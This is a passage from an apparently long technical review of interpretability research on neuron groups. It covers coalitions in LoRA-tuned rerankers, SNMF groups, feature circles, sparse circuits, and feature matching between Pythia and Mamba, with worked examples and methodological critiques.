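PAS is directly vulnerable to this problem. In the published version, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate it by multiplying a second derivative by the two neurons' changes in activation, then averaging over inputs. With r = 1 and no non-linearity, the product of the changes is b_i · b_j · s², which has the same sign on every input, so it doesn't cancel out in the average. If the second derivative were also the same positive number for every pair, PAS would rank the partners of every neuron with a positive b by the partners' b values alone, and these neurons would all have the same few top partners. The resulting groups would reflect how strongly the adapter acts on each neuron rather than which neurons work together.

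It is unclear whether the program used this formula. In their preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues multiplied the second derivative by the average product of the activations themselves, which the adapter's rank does not restrict in the same way. The reported results stayed the same after the formula was changed.

OCA uses a neuron's activations, which are its activations before tuning plus the adapter's change. Unless that change is large, OCA mostly reflects co-activation that already existed. Ablating its groups still did at least twice as much damage as ablating the best clusters. The rank argument therefore can't easily explain the whole advantage of the coalitions, though it could explain why PAS does better than OCA.

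The ablation test has a similar problem, because it restores the pre-trained weights. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, do the same for attention heads and explain that this measures the value of fine-tuning a component, not the damage from destroying it. The test can therefore find groups only within the adapter's changes. A group of neurons that pre-training linked and fine-tuning left unchanged would show no drop.

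A shared signal can also inflate the drop, because it makes neurons that push the score in the same direction on one passage tend to do so on others. Resetting 28 neurons that each raise the score by one unit lowers it by 28. If each neuron instead raised or lowered the score by one unit at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and resetting them would typically shift the score by about 5.

One possible control would be to shuffle the rows of B among the neurons. This preserves the rank and the set of mixes but removes the match between neurons and mixes that training produced. If coalitions scored just as high on PAS after the shuffle, they would be a product of the rank.

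### Do adapted models resemble fully tuned ones?

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change a model's weights in clearly different ways. The rank argument would matter less if the changes were similar. They compared the weights using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input directions and the output patterns they produce, ranked by strength. They call an output pattern in the tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine with every output pattern in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

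Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten strongest patterns in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, adapters had them at ranks up to at least 256, while fully tuned models almost never did. An adapter of rank 2,048, trained on mathematics, had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning. Rank is not the only cause. When they fixed the scaling constant α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, intruders appeared at every rank. Higher learning rates also produced more of them.

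For W_up, an output pattern is a list of strengths across all the neurons in the layer, so an intruder there is a new way for the whole layer to respond together, as the rank argument predicts. But intruders seem to contribute little to the new task. In one LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its size lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent and reduced forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before tuning, by a third. Resetting a coalition, however, harms performance on the new task. This is some evidence that coalitions are more than the neurons an intruder drives most strongly, although the models and tasks differ and the intruder study did not examine groups of neurons.

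*How Relevance Emerges* (Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan, 2025) is closer to the coalition study. It tuned the same three base models to rank passages, using adapters of four different ranks. The table gives the NDCG@10 scores on the 2019 TREC queries.

| Rank | LLaMA | Mistral | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.751 | 0.728 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.579 | 0.756 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.686 | 0.749 |
| 32 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

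Rank 1 was already enough, so even the extreme case of one signal per matrix is a realistic way to build a reranker. A rank-8 adapter might also rely mainly on one of its eight signals, though we can't tell from the scores alone. The researchers have released their models, so one could run the coalition method at each rank. If low rank creates the groups, they should be strongest at rank 1 and weaker at rank 32.

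The same study shows that the location of the groups depends on which parts of the model the adapter can change. In a LLaMA reranker with adapters on both attention and MLPs, removing the attention adapters lowered the score from 0.766 to 0.434. Yet a LLaMA model trained with adapters on the MLPs alone reached 0.750, or 98 per cent of the full score. With attention frozen, the MLPs evidently learned functions that attention would otherwise have shared. Chowdhury and colleagues tuned only the MLPs, so some of their coalitions may perform functions that attention performs in an ordinarily tuned reranker. Perlman and colleagues found that in RankLLaMA-7B, which has both kinds of adapter, omitting the attention updates hurt performance most in layers 10 to 18, which overlap with the layers where the coalitions were found.

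Nijasure and colleagues did not fully fine-tune a reranker for comparison. Work that compares full fine-tuning with LoRA looks at other units. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, traced circuits, the networks of connected components that carry out a task, while models learned arithmetic. During tuning, the components stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much. An appendix covers the changes under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. But these circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, and an MLP can belong to a circuit under both methods even if its neurons play different roles in each. The two methods also differ somewhat in their effect on behaviour. According to the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), instruction tuning with LoRA shifts a model's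 predictions less than full fine-tuning does.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) leaves open whether adapters create entirely new features. Prasanth K put adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B and trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the tuned and original residual streams. On average, the closest match between a feature of the difference and any feature of the original model had a cosine of 0.07. Prasanth K compares this with about zero, the expected value for a single pair of random directions, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would also have a cosine of about 0.07. The features therefore match the original ones no better than chance. They could be new, or many of them could have barely moved from their random starting positions.

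The paper also reports that the difference varies in every coordinate of the residual stream, and from this it concludes that the difference is not confined to a few dimensions. This does not follow, because a change along a single direction alters every coordinate where that direction is nonzero. The study has no fully tuned model for comparison either, so its results cannot be attributed to the adapter's low rank.

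### Blackwell's clusters

In *The Pattern Holds*, an informal study from 2026, Blackwell examined groups of features instead of neurons. Blackwell used LoRA to tune one base model on the philosophy of Marcus Aurelius and on 1,200 synthetic advertisements in 12 styles, then extracted features with sparse autoencoders and used k-means to group those that tended to be active on the same passages.

The clusters seemed to have recognisable themes. At layer 16 of the Marcus Aurelius model, the largest was active on passages about death and impermanence. In the advertising model, clusters followed broad registers, such as warm storytelling or formal prose, rather than the 12 individual styles. Both models had a few small clusters whose features rose and fell almost together, and several larger, looser ones. Each analysis also found at least one active cluster with almost no average effect on the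 output.

The separation between the clusters was weak. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that items lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. For features that the base and tuned models share, the scores were:

| Text | Layer | Silhouette, five clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Aurelius | 16 | 0.098 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 22 | 0.119 |
| Advertisements | 22 | 0.061 |

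K-means returns five clusters whether or not the data contain any, so recurring themes are better evidence of real groups than the clusters' existence. Blackwell also argues that groups matter more than single features, because the strongest cluster at layer 16 had a peak effect of 1.449, seven times that of the best single feature tested there. But that cluster has 81 features, so an average contribution of 0.018 from each would produce the same total, and there is no random set of 81 features for comparison.

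The result most relevant to adapters is that 81 features active only in the tuned advertising model had a silhouette score of 0.439, far above the 0.061 of the shared features. One would expect this if a few adapter signals drove the 81 features. Blackwell instead suggests that they cluster well because tuning built them for particular styles, and the data fit both explanations. Another concern is that the sparse autoencoder had 12,000 features but only 2,400 training vectors, so it could have given individual passages their own features.

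Blackwell's study tests whether a pattern holds across tasks and depths. It does not test whether the pattern holds across architectures, because both adapters modify the same base model. It also cannot isolate the adapter's effect, because every tuned model has an adapter.

### A network without an adapter

The digit classifier was trained from scratch without an adapter, and its coalitions also beat every baseline, so the method can succeed without an adapter. This does not rule out the rank argument for the language models, whose coalitions could still come from their adapters, since different causes can produce similar groups. The classifier also has no earlier weights to subtract, so its version of PAS cannot use a change due to tuning, which is what low rank constrains.

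The classifier may also have a bottleneck of its own. Its last layer uses only ten directions of the normalised residual stream, one per digit, and training pushes the 256 coordinates to carry those ten signals. Coordinates that carry the same signal will vary together, much like neurons under a low-rank adapter, and the high digit purity of the coalitions fits this explanation. A reranker has a single output, so full fine-tuning might also push its neurons into groups. In that case the narrow task would create the groups, and the adapter would only make them more distinct.

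Running the method on a fully tuned reranker would separate the two causes. Such a model has weights from before tuning, so both PAS and the ablation test would work unchanged.

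## Do groups found by other methods recur from model to model?

The hedonic-game method assumes that every neuron belongs to exactly one coalition and that every coalition stays within one layer. Other researchers have dropped one or both assumptions, or have grouped features instead of neurons. If their groups also recur from model to model, the evidence that groups are a general property of networks no longer depends on one algorithm. But these studies analyse each model separately, so they cannot support the fifth claim, that groups match one to one across models.

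### Splitting activations into overlapping groups

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, treat a group as a weighted combination of neurons that tend to be active together. They find the combinations with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, or SNMF. The input is a table A of one layer's activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and the method approximates it as a product:

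A ≈ Z · Y, with no negative entries in Y

Each column of Z defines a group by giving every neuron a positive, negative or zero weight. Each column of Y lists how strongly each group contributes to one token. Shafran and colleagues keep the groups small by setting all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero.

A hypothetical example has four neurons and two groups, one for Monday and one for Saturday. The token "Monday" contains the Monday group once, "Saturday" contains the Saturday group twice, and "Mon–Sat" contains each group once.

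| Neuron | Monday group | Saturday group | Activation on "Monday" | On "Saturday" | On "Mon–Sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The algorithm works out the groups and their coefficients from the last three columns alone. Neuron 1 belongs to both groups, which a division into coalitions would not allow. Coefficients cannot be negative, so groups can be added together on a token but not subtracted. If negative coefficients were allowed, "days in general" and "Monday minus Saturday" would fit the activations equally well.

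Even with the ban, the answer is not unique. One could replace the Saturday group with (1, −0.5, 3, 0.5), which is the old group minus half the Monday group. "Saturday" would then contain the Monday group once and the new group twice, and the fit would still be exact, but the two groups would share three neurons instead of one. Setting small weights to zero makes the first answer more likely but does not guarantee it. Shafran and colleagues started the algorithm in three different ways and got similar average scores, but they do not report whether the groups were the same. The coalition study does not report this either.

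They tested the groups in two ways. For detection, GPT-4o-mini described what the strongest tokens of each group had in common, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the group's average match with the fitting sentences to its average match with the others. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, more than three quarters of the groups scored above zero. Llama's average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, Llama's groups matched the fitting sentences about 20 times as strongly as the non-fitting ones in the first layer, but only 1.6 times as strongly in the last.

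The steering test strengthened or reversed a group while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then rated how well the text expressed the group's concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. SNMF groups beat SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on sentences without a concept from those on sentences with it. Among the five Llama layers with published averages, the highest average combined score was 0.45 out of 2, in layer 23 (of layers 0 to 31). A typical group therefore steered the model rather weakly, although scores varied widely between groups.

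The comparison with published SAEs may favour SNMF. A random sample of 100 features from a very long list will contain many narrow ones, while SNMF's 100 groups had to cover the whole layer, and broad concepts may be easier to express in a short text. Shafran and colleagues removed this advantage by also training SAEs with the same number of features on the same data, and SNMF beat those too. But their baselines do not include random sets of neurons or single neurons. The result supports the second claim when SNMF is compared with other ways of finding features, but it does not show that a group does more than its strongest member.

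Shafran and colleagues steered only Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in this test, although they also name GPT-2 when they report the steering results in their abstract. Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, while GPT-2 has plain ones. The steering result therefore covers only gated MLPs, unlike the detection result, which covers both kinds.

### Do related concepts reuse the same neurons?

Shafran and colleagues then examined how the groups relate to one another. They factorised GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about units of time, then repeatedly factorised the resulting groups, allowing fewer groups each time. Groups for single days merged into groups for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general. The groups for the seven days shared many of their strongest neurons with one another but few with randomly chosen groups.

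To test whether this structure affects the output, they separated the neurons that all seven groups share (the core) from those in only one day's group. They amplified each set in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the day names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

| Day | Its own neurons: change for this day | Its own neurons: average change for the other six | Core neurons: change for this day |
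|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | −0.83 | 5.8 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | −2.72 | 5.7 |
| Wednesday | 2.5 | −3.13 | 5.4 |
| Thursday | 4.5 | −0.60 | 5.8 |
| Friday | 1.3 | −2.42 | 6.0 |
| Saturday | 2.4 | −0.25 | 5.4 |
| Sunday | 2.6 | −1.22 | 4.7 |

Each day's neurons promote that day, and they suppress the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions are Thursday's neurons, which also promote Wednesday, and Saturday's, which also promote Sunday. Tuesday's neurons barely promote Tuesday and work mainly by suppressing the other days.

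The evidence for the core is less complete because the published results include only the seven days and no other words. The core raises the scores of all seven days by similar amounts, but if it raised the score of every word in the vocabulary by 5.5, the model's probabilities would not change. This problem does not affect the differences between days in the other rows.

These neurons can pick out a day without synergy, even if their effects only add up. In that case, amplifying both the core and Tuesday's own neurons would raise Tuesday by 6.2 and the other days by 2.8 on average. Shafran and colleagues describe the combination as additive, but they did not test this by amplifying both sets together. Their groups may therefore be a different phenomenon from the coalitions, which Chowdhury and colleagues selected for positive interactions. All the published weekday results with a named model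 come from GPT-2, so they are not evidence that Llama or Gemma reuses neurons in the same way.

### The circle of weekdays

A network may need a group of directions to represent some concepts. Suppose it places the days of the week on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn further on. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. Moving two days forward means rotating the point by 103 degrees, and calculating either new coordinate requires both old ones.

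Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such cases by clustering SAE features. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during calendar arithmetic, and concluded that the models use the circles to find the answer. This gives some support to the fourth claim, that groups with the same function exist in different networks. The circles are also one of the few groupings found in both a plain and a gated transformer, although the interventions were only on gated ones.

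The weekday neurons found by Shafran and colleagues offer a rough comparison. If the model arranged weekdays in a circle, strengthening one day should favour its neighbours and lower the days on the opposite side most. A day's own neurons lower neighbouring days by 1.2 on average and days two or three steps away by 1.8, so the effect does not keep growing with distance as it would on a circle. This is weak evidence against a circle in GPT-2 Large, because the test leaves out neurons that only some of the days share, which are the most likely to link neighbours.

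### Clusters of interacting features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* takes a different approach. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once and describes them all with one set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) scores two of these features by how much they meet at the same MLP neurons. For each neuron and token, the method finds the dominant feature, i, which has the largest effect on the neuron's input. The score for another feature, j, is:

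I(i, j) = (size of the neuron's output weights / N) × |j's contribution to the neuron's input|

N is a constant for the layer. The score is an upper bound on the error in predicting the neuron's output from its dominant feature alone, so it differs from the interaction between two units in the coalition study. The table compares the two for a ReLU neuron, leaving out the output weights and N.

| Input from i | Input from j | Bias | Output with both | Output with i only | Output with j only | Crosscoder score | Ablation interaction |
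|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The crosscoder score is the same for an additive pair, a pair that partly cancels out and a synergistic pair. A cluster with high scores is therefore a set of features that use the same neurons, whether or not they cooperate. The researchers also ran ablations based on Shapley–Taylor indices, which do distinguish these cases, and found similar overall results. However, they compared the importance of dominant features, not the clusters.

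They applied the score to a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A clustering algorithm divided the features into 73 clusters. To test whether the clusters made sense, they gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. GPT-4o chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the test covered only clusters of 3 to 25 features, and the average cluster had 21, so it may have left out a large share of the features.

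A cluster of near-duplicates would also pass this test. The strongest interaction is between a feature for "liked" and one for "loved", and many other top pairs are almost as close in meaning. But only one of the 20 strongest pairs is also among the 20 pairs with the most similar directions, so the score does more than find duplicates. Running the judge on clusters built from similar directions would show how much more it does. The researchers also did not ablate any cluster, so there is no causal evidence that a cluster's members act as a unit.

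The paper reports the clusters in only one model, but it repeats another experiment in other models, testing how far features can avoid sharing neurons. In an ordinary crosscoder for the story model, the dominant feature supplies 30 per cent of the total feature input to an average neuron. Adding a penalty for interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent increase in reconstruction error. The trade-off looked much the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but the largest model is only about 70 times the size of the smallest.

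The pattern broke down in a one-layer transformer trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60 per cent. Each neuron in that network depends on at least two features, a sine and a cosine, so one feature cannot replace both. This result is a reason for caution about the third claim, that groups have similar statistics in different networks. The statistics agreed across transformers of different sizes trained on text, but differed in this transformer, which was trained on another task.

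### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a behaviour and look for the smallest set of neurons that produces it. The set can span every layer. They rank neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the output, and take the highest-ranked ones as the circuit.

The attribution method treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplier for the given input, then multiplies each neuron's activation, or its change from a contrasting input, by the resulting gradient. Gated MLPs need a correction because they multiply two values together, and the method counts the product twice. If a gate value of 3 multiplies an up value of 4, the activation is 12, but the method credits 12 to each value. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at every such product. This correction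 would be wrong for a plain MLP, so anyone who applies the method to another architecture has to change it.

Their main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Two measures show how well a circuit explains this preference:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of the preference that remains when all neurons outside the circuit take their average values. It should be close to 1.
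- **Completeness** is the share that remains when the circuit itself takes its average values. It should be close to 0.

A circuit of about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons was nearly perfect on both measures on held-out sentences. These circuits include only MLP neurons, so attention remains intact throughout the test. The 200 neurons are enough only if attention has already brought the subject's number to the right place, and a network without attention would need other parts to do this.

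In an earlier comparison that used a different attribution method, circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP's output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made from neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate. For the digit classifier, Chowdhury and colleagues used coordinates of the residual stream as players, so their groups may also have to be much larger than groups of neurons to explain the same behaviour.

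Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and report that the results support the same conclusions. Llama and Gemma both have gated MLPs, which Arora and colleagues suggest may have let networks hold more features while keeping their activations sparse. If so, circuits in a plain MLP could be larger, but comparing two gated families cannot show whether they are.

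A case study by Arora and colleagues comes closest to finding the same groups in two models. Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features, instead of neurons, to trace how another language model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution for this question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match Lindsey and colleagues' categories.

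| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

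This is evidence for the fourth claim, because groups with similar functions appear in two models and most of them have the expected effect. But the researchers knew the categories in advance and selected 23 of 257 neurons by hand, so some of the agreement may come from the selection. They also chose the multiplier separately for each group. A stricter test would let an algorithm form the groups and would choose multipliers for random sets of neurons in the same way.

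Turning just one neuron in the "say a capital" group down or up changed the model's first choice from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. For this step, the group may explain little more than that neuron alone. All six groups contain neurons from more than one layer, so methods that divide each layer separately, such as the hedonic-game method and SNMF, would split every group.

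### Neuron groups in vision networks, and patterns across whole layers

All the networks so far in this section are transformers trained on text or arithmetic. NeurFlow (Cao and colleagues, 2025) clusters neurons in convolutional networks, which are image models that slide small filters across a picture instead of using attention. Its neurons are units in convolutional layers, not channels inside MLP blocks. Shafran and colleagues cite it as recent work that found meaningful groups of neurons. NeurFlow suggests that grouping is useful outside transformers, but it does not show that any particular finding from language models carries over, because the method, units and task all differ.

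Two other lines of work cover more language models but describe layers rather than groups with a joint function. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) sort gated neurons into classes by comparing the direction each neuron reads from the residual stream with the direction it writes back. A neuron that writes what it reads strengthens that direction, and one that writes the opposite weakens it. Across many models, strengthening neurons are most common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tend more towards weakening neurons. This supports the third claim for gated transformers. But a class may contain thousands of neurons that never act together, so it is not a coalition or a circuit. The classes would also need a new definition for a plain MLP, which has no separate gate direction to compare.

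Work from 2026 on a "synergistic core" also reports that synergy varies with depth, with the most in the middle layers of several language-model families. It measures information-theoretic synergy, not the ablation interaction. The coalition study covered only layers 7 to 14 of each model, so it cannot show whether its coalitions are also stronger in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

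### What recurs, and what nobody has tested

The table lists the four groupings with the most detailed evidence. "Plain" and "gated" refer to the MLPs.

| Grouping | Where researchers found the groups | Where they intervened on them | Claims with some support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF groups (Shafran and colleagues) | Llama, Gemma (gated); GPT-2 (plain) | Steering in Llama and Gemma; weekday neurons in GPT-2 | 1 and 2 |
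| Circles (Engels and colleagues) | GPT-2 (plain); Mistral (gated) | Mistral and Llama | 1 and 4 |
| Interaction clusters (*Interactions between crosscoder features*) | One small story-writing model | None | 3, for the sharing of neurons but not for the clusters |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Llama and Gemma (gated) | Agreement in both; the Dallas question in Llama | 1 and 4 |

The best-supported similarity in how models are organised is that, in several transformers, a small part of the network accounts for a particular behaviour and units take part in more than one concept. The more specific finding of a shared core with specialised neurons around it has causal support only in GPT-2. No study covered here compared the effects of intervening on the same kind of group in both a plain and a gated model.

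Groups also recur at similar depths, but the design of a transformer explains some of this. In the Dallas circuit, neurons for the city are in the first six layers and those for saying "Austin" are in the last two. Early layers have done too little computation to represent much beyond the words of the question, and the answer has to appear in the last layers. The position of the intermediate steps is more informative. The Texas group in that circuit has one neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 21.

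Agreement in content is harder to judge because researchers chose much of the content. Weekdays appear in both the SNMF and the circle studies, but Shafran and colleagues looked for them in sentences about time. Arora and colleagues took their questions about state capitals from the earlier study they wanted to reproduce. These choices make comparison easier, but we still don't know what share of one model's groups would turn up in another.

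The largest gap in this evidence concerns attention. Every network in these studies has it except those in NeurFlow, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the groups depend on it. SNMF would be the easiest method to try on other networks, because it needs only a table of activations and allows negative values. Its formula would not need to change for the digit classifier or for a language model such as Mamba, although researchers would first have to choose which of the network's units to put in the rows.

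## Do groups match when two architectures are compared directly?

A direct comparison runs two networks on the same inputs and looks for parts of one that behave like parts of the other. Researchers began with networks that differ only in their random seed, and these pairs remain a useful baseline. If a group in one network has no match in another network of the same architecture, a similar mismatch between two architectures is little evidence that the difference in architecture caused it.

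### Early comparisons of vision networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds. All four had the same design, adapted from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly. To find out whether similar units produced this similar performance, the researchers recorded the activations of every unit (in most layers, a convolutional filter) and calculated the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another.

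Li and colleagues matched the units in two ways. In one, each unit is paired with its most correlated counterpart, even if another unit has the same one. In the other, each unit gets a different counterpart, and the pairs are chosen to maximise the total correlation. Many units had the same counterpart under both methods. When sharing was allowed, correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only in some training runs. Average agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

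Where the two matching methods disagreed, the one-to-one partners were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of filters for the same subject. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, the program has to pair one of the six with an almost unrelated filter. They also looked for matches between groups, by predicting each unit from a few units in the other network and by clustering units from both networks. They concluded that small groups of units span the same subspaces in different networks, although the individual units differ. A group's subspace is the set of all weighted sums of its members' activations.

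### A rotated pair

Two groups can match exactly even if none of their members do. Suppose two networks process the same four photographs. The first network has a unit W for warmth of colour and a unit B for brightness. The second has a unit S that adds warmth and brightness, and a unit D that subtracts brightness from warmth.

| Photograph | W | B | S = W + B | D = W − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, medium brightness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
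| Neutral, bright | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cold, medium brightness | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Neutral, dark | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

W has a correlation of 0.71 with both S and D, while B has a correlation of 0.71 with S and −0.71 with D. A one-to-one matching would pair W with D and B with S, even though the two members of each pair do different jobs. As groups, W and B can reproduce S and D perfectly, and vice versa, because W = (S + D) / 2 and B = (S − D) / 2. Apart from scale and a change of sign, S and D are W and B rotated by 45 degrees. Correlations can fall further in larger groups. Mixing 16 uncorrelated units in equal proportions can reduce the size of every correlation between an original unit and a mixed one to 0.25 without changing the subspace they span.

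Ablation would also show that the groups match across the two networks but their individual members do not. Removing W from the first network deletes its information about warmth but not brightness, while removing S from the second damages its information about both. Removing the whole pair from either network deletes both kinds of information.

The match depends on the units being linear. If both networks set negative activations to zero, W and B would each be active on one photograph, and D would be active on the warm and dark ones. No combination of W and B would be active on the dark photograph, so the groups would no longer match exactly. Rotated groups are therefore more likely in the residual stream than in the hidden layer of an MLP.

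A grouping method might also miss the pair. OCA, the co-activation score in the coalition study, would be 0 for both W and B and S and D, because the members of each pair are uncorrelated. Two networks can therefore share a subspace even when the score gives no evidence of a group in either network.

### Testing whether two groups span the same space

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) turned this idea into a formal test for networks with the same architecture and different seeds. Each neuron's activations on d inputs form a list of d numbers, and a group's representation is the subspace that its lists span. Two groups match exactly if they span the same subspace. They match approximately if a weighted sum of the neurons in either group can reproduce each neuron in the other with a small error. The test ignores rotation because the next layer takes weighted sums of the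 activations, so that layer could extract the same information from either group.

The convolutional layers agreed less than the researchers had expected. Li and colleagues looked for approximate relations among a few units, while the formal test requires each group to reconstruct all of the other to within a set error, so the two results do not contradict each other.

A reply, *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019), disputes the measure. The measure can overstate or understate similarity. Suppose each layer has 96 units and the test uses 50 inputs. Unless many units duplicate one another, both layers span every possible list of 50 numbers, so any two networks match perfectly. With a million inputs, a little noise in each unit rules out an exact match even if the networks otherwise compute the same things. Allowing some error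 solves this, but the result then depends on how much error the researcher allows.

### Groups that the architecture creates

An architecture can also produce groups by itself. The original AlexNet divided several layers into two halves, with few connections between them, so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. After training, the first-layer filters in one half mainly detected colour, while those in the other mainly detected edges regardless of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that related neurons tend to gather in the same branch when a layer has separate branches, and that similar specialisations recur in different architectures and tasks.

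Li and colleagues removed AlexNet's split from their networks to study only groups that arise without it. The same precaution matters when comparing architectures. Two networks may share a group because their designers gave both the same branches. A network without branches could learn the same features but scatter them across a whole layer, so the features would generalise but the grouping would not.

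### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that processes text by updating a fixed-size state. A transformer can use attention to look back at any earlier token, but Mamba can use only what remains in its state. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it.

Wang and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. The models are similar in size and share the same training data and tokenizer, so the comparison isolates architecture fairly well. They found almost no correspondence between individual neurons, even when they used the nearest equivalent they could find in Mamba, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every block of both models. They then ran the models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the most correlated feature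 anywhere in Mamba.

To interpret the scores, they made two further comparisons that leave out the change of architecture.

| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

A perfect match would score 1, so the comparison with Mamba falls short by 0.26. Of this shortfall, 0.19 remains even when both sets of SAEs come from the same model. Changing the model's seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02, or about 8 per cent of the shortfall.

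Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's score in the second Pythia model from its score in Mamba. More than 60 per cent of the differences were close to zero, but the middle 90 per cent or so ranged from −0.22 to 0.14. Architecture therefore matters much more for some features than it does on average, although some of this spread must come from chance differences between training runs.

The estimate of 0.02 may also be too low. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search covered about 590,000 candidate features in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia model. A larger pool gives each feature more chances of a good match.

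Many of the matching features are also very simple, which is another reason for caution. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but when Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs, most responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models receive the same tokens, so any network that keeps a record of its current token could have these features. The baselines do not include an untrained Mamba, which would have been a good control. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below 0.2 had no clear meaning.

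Subtracting the score from the second Pythia model helps because simple features score highly in both comparisons and largely cancel out. But this also pulls the average difference towards zero, so the average could be small even if there is a larger effect on the complex features, which are more interesting for a study of groups.

Matching features also tend to occur at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia, for example, is most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba. This is agreement on what Trott calls the positional axis. When Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba to Pythia instead, the scores were somewhat higher, apparently because a larger share of Mamba's layers contain simple features. They repeated the analysis on RWKV, another language model without standard attention, and found similar but slightly lower correlations.

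### Do the two models use the same induction circuit?

Correlated features may still take part in different computations, so Wang and colleagues also examined induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Finch" and later "Ada" again, the model should predict "Finch" next.

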